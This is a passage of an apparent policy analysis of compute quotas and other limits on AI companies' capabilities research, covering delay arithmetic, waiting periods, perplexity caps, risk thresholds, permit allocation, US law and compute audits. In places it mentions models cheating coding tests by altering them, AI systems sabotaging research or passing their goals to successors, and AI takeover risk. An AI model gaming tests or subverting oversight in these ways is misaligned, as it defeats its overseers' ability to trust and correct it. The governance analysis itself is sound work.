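| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The compute in the top two rows counts towards the quota, so the capabilities share falls from 66 to 20 percent. Larsen and Dean assume a lower share, 15 percent, when they estimate the delay. About 70 percent of the freed compute goes to customers. The company therefore does less research without losing income, provided that customers want 2.7 times as much service at a price that covers its costs.

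The August version is stricter. It would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. These minimums would apply once AI can fully automate software engineering, whereas Larsen and Dean would start in January 2027 regardless of what AI can do by then. The AI Futures Project also suggests raising the customer minimum to 100 percent as a stopgap, which would amount to a pause.

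Requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on serving customers gives them a reason to disguise research as customer use. An outside firm could rent a company's model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The August plan would therefore stop companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. The November plan allows training on customer data but counts the compute behind it as capabilities research.

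### What a constant percentage does

Suppose a company with a million H100-equivalents spends 66 percent of them on capabilities research, and a quota cuts this to 15 percent. Its research compute falls from 660,000 H100-equivalents to 150,000, a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute triples every year, so does its research allowance:

months until research compute returns to its old level = 12 × log 4.4 ÷ log 3 ≈ 16

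After 16 months the company has 4.4 million H100-equivalents, and 15 percent of them is 660,000, as much research compute as it had before the quota. At the 2.25-fold yearly growth in Dean's compute forecast, the recovery takes 22 months. It is faster if the company starts with a smaller research share. OpenAI gave roughly half of its compute to research and training in 2025, and after a cut from 50 to 15 percent, the amount would recover in 13 months at threefold yearly growth.

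A constant percentage therefore doesn't slow the growth of research compute after the initial cut. It puts the company about 16 months behind where it would have been and keeps it there. A simple calculation shows how this affects progress. Assume that progress depends only on all the research compute a company has ever used, and that this total has been tripling every year:

| Progress that would have taken | Time under the quota | Delay |
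|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1 year | 25 months | 13 months |
| 2 years | 39 months | 15 months |
| 3 years | 52 months | 16 months |

The quota delays the first year's worth of progress by 13 months, but the third year's worth adds less than one month to the delay. To hold research compute steady while total compute triples each year, a regulator would have to lower the share from 15 percent to 5 percent after one year and 1.7 percent after two. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, the regulator would have to divide the share by nine every year to hold effective research compute steady. An absolute limit on research compute wouldn't rise with the company's total, so the regulator wouldn't have to lower it to offset growth in total compute.

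A percentage quota also lets a company use more compute for research if it expands its other computing. At 15 percent, each extra research chip requires almost six extra chips for other work. This makes research more expensive but sets no fixed limit on it, and a company with a huge customer business gets a larger allowance than a small laboratory. The total in Larsen and Dean's example includes idle chips. If a quota counted them too, a company could raise its allowance by buying old chips and leaving them switched off, so it would be safer to calculate the percentage from chips in use.

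### The model behind the delay

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap would cause a delay of about a year, which is close to the delays in the table above. The similarity is only weak support, because the table does not account for AI systems speeding up research as they improve.

The August paper models its own quota with the AI Futures Model, the group's simulation of AI progress. It takes the median parameters of two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, as the course of events without a quota. The main assumptions about the quota are:

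- It starts when AI fully automates software engineering.
- Companies spend the remaining 5 percent on capabilities research, which includes training, experiments and running AI researchers.
- Safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5 percent would.

The modelled company thus behaves as if it spent 10 percent of its compute on capabilities. The most important assumption is that a fifth of the compute for safety research ends up helping capabilities, because this supplies half of the 10 percent and has little evidence behind it. If half of the safety compute helped capabilities, the effective share would be 17.5 percent. The company would then get back to its old level of research compute in under 15 months instead of almost 21, assuming it started from 66 percent and its total compute tripled every year.

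The effect of less compute on the pace of research is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu's formula implies that research output would fall by a factor of 4.4, the same as compute. The pace of discovery would probably fall by less, because parallel projects overlap. If it varied with the square root of research effort, it would fall by a factor of about 2.1. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies that give up a large share of their compute would lose less of their lead over China than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last.

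Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over. They would use the time to put a more durable regime in place, such as Plan A or the much longer halt called Plan S.

### Most of the time comes early

The AI Futures Project raises a serious objection to its own proposal. A quota set at a constant percentage adds most of the extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time late in the intelligence explosion, when going too fast is more dangerous and the AIs are good enough to help with alignment research.

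Suppose that at full speed the early part of an intelligence explosion takes 12 months and the final part takes two. If a quota makes all research three times slower, it adds 24 months to the early part and only four to the final part. This example applies when better AI researchers drive progress. When growth in chips drives it, the delay levels off, as in the table. A quota that tightened as AI systems improved would shift more of the delay to the final part.

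The start date has a similar effect. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for the full automation of software engineering. If a quota starts two years before full automation, 15 of the 16 months of delay come before that point, by the simple calculation above. Starting early gives companies and auditors practice, and it avoids the risk that governments never act. But if a government starts a quota in January 2027 and never lowers the percentage, most of the delay may come before AI systems can do the research.

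Extra time early on has some value of its own. If a company can't protect its models from theft, spending longer with weaker models limits what thieves can take. The group also points out that improving security during a slowdown could give American companies a larger lead later.

### Where capabilities research ends

Larsen and Dean classify a job by its effects, so any job that improves capabilities counts towards the quota, even if it also makes models safer. A company therefore cannot exempt a project simply by calling it safety research.

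In practice the line can't be that strict, because almost any finding about a model might help someone improve it. So Larsen and Dean's other research category allows "minimal" effects on capabilities. They argue that the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use exempt compute for large capability gains. Two cases show how hard this standard is to apply.

Models that learn coding by reinforcement learning sometimes cheat, for instance by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Suppose a safety team finds a training method that stops this. The method makes the model more honest, but also better at writing code that works. Judged by its effects, the project is capabilities research, so under a 15 percent cap the safety team would have to compete for chips with the teams building the next model, and it might lose. The company also has to classify the project within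 two weeks, before anyone knows the results. If a project that looked harmless produces a major improvement in coding six months later, its compute will already have been misclassified in a dozen published reports.

Suppose a company counts the compute used to run a customer's coding agent as customer service, then three months later trains its next model on the agent's successful sessions. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, that compute belongs in the capabilities share, because the sessions turned out to be training data. But the company may already have reported it as customer service. A regulator could correct the earlier report or count the compute in the month when the training takes place. Counting it later is simpler, but the company could then generate as much data as it liked under a temporary quota and train on it after the quota ended. The August plan's ban on training on customer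 data avoids both problems, but it forbids a common way of improving products.

Classifying projects by their purpose instead would exempt the research on cheating, as long as its aim was safety. The waiting period that Anthropic adopted in November uses this kind of test, applying to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". A purpose test protects safety research better, but it relies on the company's stated intentions. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work and decides for itself what qualifies.

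Larsen and Dean would have each report describe about 30 exempt projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, so that outsiders could see what the company counts as exempt. A sample of 30 would include at least one capabilities research project 96 percent of the time if a tenth of the exempt compute really went to such research, but only 45 percent of the time if 2 percent did. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own short description.

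### Publishing the research instead

For its safety minimum, the AI Futures Project prefers a rule that doesn't depend on distinguishing safety research from capabilities research. A company would have to publish the results and code of everything it ran on its safety compute. If it did capabilities research there, it would pay for all the chips while its competitors got the benefit, so it would have little reason to try. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its effects.

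Requiring publication can make safety research less useful. The most relevant experiments use a company's real models and training code, and the company won't want to publish either. If the rule is strict, researchers will work with older models and public code, and their results may not apply to the systems they are meant to make safe. The group would allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers appeal to an auditor for more. Auditors would see the full records and make sure that companies published any progress on capabilities.

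The rule also removes only the competitive reason for doing capabilities research. If a safety team accidentally discovers a more efficient training method, publishing it gives the method to every developer, including those outside the quota. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a minimum of about 5 percent, which would be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities research. The minimum would rise towards 25 percent once the rule seemed to produce mostly safety results.

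The group considers another design about as good as this one. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights from it. The regulator would then adjust the minimum based on that estimate. This would keep dangerous methods secret, but auditors would again have to judge what research is worth, which the publication rule is meant to avoid.

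### Waiting for a threshold

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes unconditional limits, such as a 10 percent cap throughout the intelligence explosion, from conditional limits, which apply only after a specified event. IFP favours conditional incentives that begin when automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk. IFP would set a separate threshold for each dangerous research activity, and some of the freed compute and staff could go to safety research or work on making society more resilient.

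This policy has little downside if the risks never appear. IFP hopes that people who disagree about the future could also support it, because those who doubt that AI can greatly speed up its own development should expect the limits never to apply. The policy would allow fast progress. IFP wants to avoid daily jumps like the one in cyber abilities that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but says that paced automated research might still improve AI much faster than today.

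It is hard to measure when AI research has crossed a threshold. In the evidence IFP reviewed, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If a law had imposed limits when progress sped up, Anthropic's results would have supported applying them, but Epoch AI's would not. IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis and wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

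Delay does more harm here than in most regulation. In one of its examples, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all cognitive work. Six months spent arguing about whether AI had crossed a threshold would use up a third of that time. Companies could reduce this risk by publishing their compute shares before any limit applied, so that regulators would then only have to set the percentage. The AI Futures Project likewise recommends trying out a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now.

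### Waiting periods for new models

Other proposals limit something besides a company's research compute:

| Limit | Catches what a share quota misses | Misses what a share quota catches |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before a new model does AI research | A sudden jump in the ability of AI researchers | Research by people and older models |
| Ceiling on how well a model predicts text | Gains from better training methods | Gains from reasoning, and the number of AI researchers |
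| Maximum level of risk | Dangerous methods that need little compute | Research whose danger the assessors underestimate |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. His speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

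A waiting period targets the feedback loop directly. If a breakthrough produces a much better AI researcher with very little compute, a share quota lets the company use it immediately, but a waiting period doesn't. A waiting period also has more effect when progress is fast. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, its best available model is on average 60 days old, and a 60-day wait doubles that to 120. If new models come every 30 days, the same wait raises the average age from 15 days to 75, a fivefold increase.

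Even so, the modelled delays are short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't delay superintelligence that long. Larsen and Dean's one-year delay is much longer, but they measured it to a different milestone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude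 between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and even this seems too generous given the 37-day delay in Gould and Bostock's model.

The AI Futures Project's August paper includes a much stronger version, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do AI research. Compared with minimums for customers and safety research, this rule would allow faster progress at low levels of capability and slow progress more at high levels, which is closer to what the group wants. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals, and the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as AI research. The group would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring,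 but only if companies couldn't abuse the exemptions.

Lifland argues that a waiting period needs the same compute records as a quota. An auditor must confirm that no internal job uses the new model and that no outside customer uses it to do research for the company. The company could also rent a competitor's newest model during the wait. Anthropic's promise, as worded, does not prevent this.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model. According to Tech Trenches, it moved the start back by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. The blog says that outsiders saw neither date and that Anthropic decides when the work is finished. It still argues that the delay was real, because the company disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its October filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement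 carries legal risk.

Delaying a training run slows AI development less than it seems to. Lifland warns of a "software overhang", in which researchers continue to find better methods during the delay and the next run uses all of them at once. Other developers could also steal or copy the methods in the meantime. A quota on research compute slows the discovery of these methods as well as their use.

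### Limits on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different unit on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the one that did:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

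A lower score is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures that OpenAI published for text from its own codebase:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

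(The conversion in the last column assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice.) So small improvements in the score have come with large changes in what the models can do.

Developers would agree not to go below a given perplexity score until their ability to monitor AI had reached a milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A perplexity limit would account for better algorithms, which compute limits miss. If a developer found a way to do the same training with a tenth of the compute, a quota would leave it free to use the compute it saved, but the same perplexity limit would still apply. Developers could also often use scaling laws to predict that a run would cross the limit.

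Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. The most damaging is that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Anthropic's old measure of effective compute had a similar problem because it relied partly on text prediction. A company could stop just above the perplexity limit, spend all its compute on reinforcement learning and run millions of copies of the resulting model as AI researchers. A share quota would count the compute used for both the reinforcement learning and the copies.

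Developers also use different test data, and competitors can't run the test on OpenAI's private code. A common test would need text that no developer had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either. As models approach it, ever smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a small measurement error could hide a dangerous model.

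The proposal is also far from being a rule. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki named no initial limit and no date. Altman backed him and called for developers to agree on how to evaluate frontier models and to challenge each model's safety case by the time anyone first uses the model. No other developer had agreed to the limits when The Vanguard USA reported on them. OpenAI did give something up by publishing its scores, which show competitors how good its models are.

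### Risk thresholds

The AI Futures Project considers compute shares an imperfect proxy for risk and would ideally limit risk directly. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period will lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a maximum, such as 1 percent a month.

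Such a limit could treat research projects differently even if they used the same number of chips. A company could lower its risk by choosing an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor, and it could move faster when it had strong evidence of safety. If the company caught a model trying to give its successor its own goals, it would have a reason to withdraw that model, whereas a share quota would let the research continue at 15 percent of the company's compute. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a related idea of Amodei's, in which a company whose model reached a certain capability would have to show that the model had specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

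As an illustration, the AI Futures Project uses a limit of 1 percent risk of AI takeover per company per month. Converted to an hourly rate, this is about 14,000 times the rate of catastrophic failure that American regulators allow for an aircraft. The group derives the limit from an example in which a takeoff at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover and regulation reduces this to about 40 percent. If three companies each ran a separate 1 percent risk every month, the combined risk would reach 40 percent after 17 months, about as long as the takeoff would last with no slowdown. Stretching the takeoff to 30 months for the same total risk would require a limit of about 0.6 percent.

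Nobody can measure such a probability, and reasonable assessors might differ by a factor of ten. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Both would find it harder to dispute a count of chip-hours. The AI Futures Project therefore considers risk limits the best regime in principle, but thinks governments could adopt compute shares sooner and that compute shares would tolerate worse administration.

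## Who sets the quotas and how they are divided

Larsen and Dean would let every company use the same percentage of its chips for research, so a company with more chips could do more research. A regulator could instead set one total for the whole industry and divide it among companies. Even if the total were the same, a company's allowance could be several times larger under one method than under another.

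### A three-company example

Suppose three companies together use a million H100-equivalents for capabilities research, and a regulator wants to cut that to 300,000. Company A has a large customer business, company B puts two-thirds of its chips into research, and company C is a laboratory that sells nothing. The figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1,000 | 600 | 200 |
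| Research before the quota | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Research allowed, by method: | | | |
| Equal amounts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shares of past research | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Same percentage of total compute (16.7%) | 167 | 100 | 33 |
| Auction, or permits that companies can trade | 200 | 80 | 20 |

The last row shows the amount each company is assumed to want at a price of $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, on top of the cost of the chips. An auction at that price would raise $3 billion for the government. If the government gave out tradable permits for free instead, the companies should end up with the same amounts of research, but those buying permits would pay those selling them. With permits based on past research, A would pay $800 million for extra permits, and B and C would receive $400 million each. If all three started with equal permits, A would pay $1 billion, of which C would receive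 $800 million.

Equal allowances are best for C, but they give every company a reason to split in two. Dividing the quota by past research favors the companies that did the most of it. A spent 40 percent of its compute on research and B spent 67 percent, yet both would get the same allowance. That result conflicts with one of IFP's criteria for a pacing policy, that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. B could also game the rule by moving all its chips to research before the reference date, which would raise its allowance to 150,000, and A and C would lose the difference. The regulator would therefore want a reference period from before anyone expected a quota, but companies had no audited records of their research compute then.

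Using the same percentage for everyone avoids arguments about the past, but it favours A. A does twice as much research as C before the quota and five times as much after it.

Trading permits would move research compute to the developers that earn the most from it. Trading makes sense for carbon because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. But a chip at the most advanced developer probably brings dangerous AI closer than a chip at a developer two years behind, so trading could raise the risk even if the total stayed the same. In a market with only three buyers, one could also buy permits just to keep them from another. The tradable permits in Plan A mostly avoid these problems because they would cover the production of consumer hardware. The AI Futures Project's August paper lists taxes and subsidies as alternatives to percentage and absolute limits but does not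 develop them.

### A limit or a tax

A regulator could also tax research compute and let companies decide how much to use. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches for a regulator who has to act before knowing what it will cost companies to comply. His result is approximately:

advantage of a tax over a limit = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about costs, c is how quickly each further cut gets more expensive, and b is how quickly each further unit of the activity gets more harmful. If harm rises steeply past some point, b is large and a limit is better. If harm rises evenly and the regulator is mainly unsure about costs, a tax is better. Greater uncertainty about costs makes the choice more important but doesn't change which option is better.

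In the example, the regulator might charge $10,000 per H100-equivalent and expect companies to use 300,000. Suppose research turns out to be worth $3,000 more per H100-equivalent than the regulator thought. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the companies will pay the tax and use 510,000. A limit of 300,000 would instead hold use at that level and raise the price of a permit to $13,000. The tax has failed if the danger climbs sharply at 400,000, but if every extra chip adds the same small harm, the limit has blocked research worth more than the harm.

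For automated AI research, a limit looks better than a tax, because a company that expects to build the first AGI might pay almost any tax. One argument for carbon taxes also doesn't apply to research compute. It holds that one year's emissions hardly change the amount of carbon in the atmosphere, so each extra tonne emitted that year does about the same harm. But if research compute triples every year, the latest year accounts for two-thirds of all the research compute ever used.

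Surprises about costs and harms are also likely to come together, because a breakthrough that makes AI research more valuable probably makes it more dangerous too. The economist Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that this kind of correlation favours limits over taxes. But nobody knows where the steep part of the harm curve begins, so a regulator could easily set the limit on the wrong side of it. felipecalerof suggests taxing compute use below a hard cap, which would at least discourage companies from using their full allowance.

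### Lessons from the EU carbon market

When the EU's carbon market opened in 2005, governments gave away most allowances and relied heavily on emissions figures the companies supplied. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, found that emissions in the first two years were about 3 percent lower than the allowances. Some of this gap came from real cuts, but without reliable earlier data it was hard to know how much. The allowance price reached about €30 a tonne in April 2006, roughly halved within weeks once the first verified emissions figures came out, and was close to zero by the end of 2007.

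A compute quota would be even more vulnerable to this problem. The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by 30 percent, ten times the surplus that made the carbon price collapse. If the three companies overstated their research compute by a third, a 70 percent cut would leave them 400,000 H100-equivalents instead of 300,000. A year of audited disclosures before the quota starts would do more to prevent this than a better formula.

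From 2008, companies could save unused allowances for later years. A recession and cheap foreign credits then produced a surplus of allowances for about 2 billion tonnes by 2013, more than a year of emissions. Saving compute permits would cause a bigger problem, because a company could use them all at once when its AI researchers were at their best. Compute permits should therefore expire at the end of each period, even though this makes their price less stable.

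### What US law allows

No federal statute was written to limit how much computing an American company does, and the government has relied on older laws instead. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the Commerce Department invoked export controls in June 2026, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its latest models for a time. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

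Export controls are a poor basis for a quota because they cover transfers to foreigners, including some foreign employees in the United States, but not what a company computes for itself. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce goods to national defence, is a better basis. Biden's executive order used it to require reports on large training runs, and the AI Futures Project mentions it as a way to control the supply of compute. A president who used it to order companies to move chips from research to serving customers would probably face a lawsuit. In a discouraging precedent, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to make power companies shift generation away from coal because Congress hadn't clearly authorised a step of such economic importance.

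An agency could probably demand reports under existing law, but a lasting quota or a tax would need legislation from Congress. The AI Futures Project believes the government could require companies to slow down now with little preparation, but it accepts that some of its proposals, and an agency with the power to compel audits, may need legislation.

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions from AI companies and send government auditors into them, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A quota would need such auditors, but nothing in the article suggests that the bill would limit compute. President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign the bill.

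The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats would also have to agree on what they want. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar calling for it again on the day Amodei published his milder principles.

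### Agreements between competitors

Companies could agree on limits among themselves without waiting for Congress, but doing so might break antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The existing protection for joint research covers only part of the risk, and private parties could also sue.

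It can be hard to defend an agreement that limits competition by arguing that it improves safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to limit research because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

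Antitrust officials have still left room for cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats. But that policy covers technical information and doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may agree on their output, their release dates or the pace of development, which is what a joint compute quota would involve.

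AI companies therefore asked for more protection. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) instead describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to put an exemption into the annual defence bill. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

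The Defense Production Act already offers a possible route, because it lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment, but using it to reduce research would be new. A quota set by statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of agreeing with each other.

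David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI need no permission to slow down. In a September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints, he called them a duopoly and told them to go ahead. He is right that a company can slow down alone without breaking antitrust law. But he also suggested that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence, and an agreement creates legal risk. The duopoly may not last. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean commentary, notes that some evaluations put Google's Gemini 4 ahead of both companies' models in coding and other areas.

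### Regulatory capture and favouritism

After Amodei's second essay on pacing came out on 30 November, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. He said Anthropic's lobbyists were promoting a bill that would regulate models above 10^25 FLOP, and that a start-up that fine-tuned an open model of that size would presumably face all the rules. He had made much the same complaint in October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

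Sacks has a point about the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will exceed it by the end of 2026, far more than just the leading companies' newest models. OhmyNews suggests that a threshold of 10^27 would be enough to cover the frontier, but the largest publicly known training run is about half that size, so it might cover no known model. A threshold of 10^26, with something like the EU's one-third rule for fine-tuning, would address most of the complaint.

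His criticism concerned a threshold, which imposes paperwork on small companies. A quota could protect the leaders more, because it stops small companies from catching up by spending more on research. In the example, applying the same percentage to all makes C's position much worse. Exempting small companies would help, provided the regulator counted affiliates together. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to Amodei's role, but the objection doesn't depend on doubting his sincerity. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for slowing it, and Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

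A government could also use quotas to favor companies it likes. IFP warns against building a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse. The AI Futures Project replies that a compute limit applies equally to all frontier companies, so a government can't use it to punish one it dislikes. A company might still bribe officials to ignore forbidden research, but chip records would make this easier to prove than it is to prove bias in an assessor's estimate of risk.

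This reply is mostly right about enforcement but too optimistic about how the rule gets written. In the example, a government that set quotas as the same percentage for each company, instead of equal amounts, would move 67,000 H100-equivalents of research from C to A and leave B's quota unchanged. It could defend either formula as fair. Officials would also decide which projects count as capabilities research and whom to audit first. Congress could remove much of this discretion by fixing the formula in law and requiring companies to publish their shares.

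### Deciding between states

Countries would disagree about allocation even more than companies would. If each country's quota followed its current share of AI compute, the United States would get over 70 percent. If quotas followed population, it would get about 4 percent and China about 17. The United States avoided this argument in 2025 by imposing allocations on other countries.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would audit each other's data centres, and each could destroy the other's AI chips, but only by losing its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half of an agreement, because the plan barely covers how the two governments would decide which uses of compute to allow. In an example from the plan, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban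 it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both sides.

The critic argues that international agreements exist to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Without such a procedure, governments would hesitate to give each other the power to damage their economies. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. By contrast, the warning of an AI takeoff might come from a panel of experts who disagree, so each government would fear that the other might destroy its chips for some unrelated reason.

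One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought its choice was best. He invited the critic to propose something better. He also argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even if countries had to improvise case by case. That may be true once a deal exists, but it doesn't address the critic's point that the missing procedure makes a deal less likely.

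Some proposals specify how decisions would be made. MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto each. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out more detailed rules for a joint project led by nine democracies. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would need at least five other founders to agree. Forethought calls the note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

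These rules would restrain the United States among its allies, but China would be unlikely to accept an American majority. A voting rule can't break a tie between two rivals with equal power, but a treaty could settle disagreements in advance by keeping any disputed method banned until both sides approve it. In the example from Plan A, this default would have given the Americans their ban without any threats. It would also let either country block useful research for as long as it liked.

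## Checking compute use inside declared data centres

A quota limits a company only if someone can find out how it used its chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has set up an independent technical check. Larsen and Dean propose to fill this gap with audited reports called verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). The method covers declared compute, meaning chips whose location and use the company has reported.

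### One month's disclosure

This example uses a 30-day month because it makes the arithmetic simpler than Larsen and Dean's two weeks. An imaginary company has 540,000 H100s and 200,000 of Google's TPUv7s.

In one of Larsen and Dean's sample log entries, an employee runs a training script on a web dataset, using 96,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia GB200s. Besides the chips, the time and the person or account responsible, each entry holds details that depend on the kind of job:

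| Kind of job | What the log also records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job (if one did), and any jobs or agents that the job started |
| Serving customers | Model, number of tokens, whether the exchange feeds into training, and the transcript unless the customer has zero data retention |
| Internal use of models | The same, plus any research jobs launched |
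| Monitoring | Model, number of tokens, the jobs it watches, and the transcript where retention rules allow |

The links between jobs will matter most once AI systems do the research. An agent might launch a hundred experiments overnight, some of which launch further agents, and there may be no employee who knows what each one was for. An auditor can use the links to trace any experiment back to the project that began it.

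The company then converts its chips to one unit. Over 720 hours, the H100s supply 389 million chip-hours. The TPUs supply 144 million, which count as 331 million at 2.3 H100-equivalents each, so the total is 720 million H100-equivalent hours. After sorting the jobs by use, the company estimates how much compute sat idle because of downtime, spare machines or new racks that hadn't started work:

| Use | Million hours | Share |
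|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 100.8 | 14% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 7.2 | 1% |
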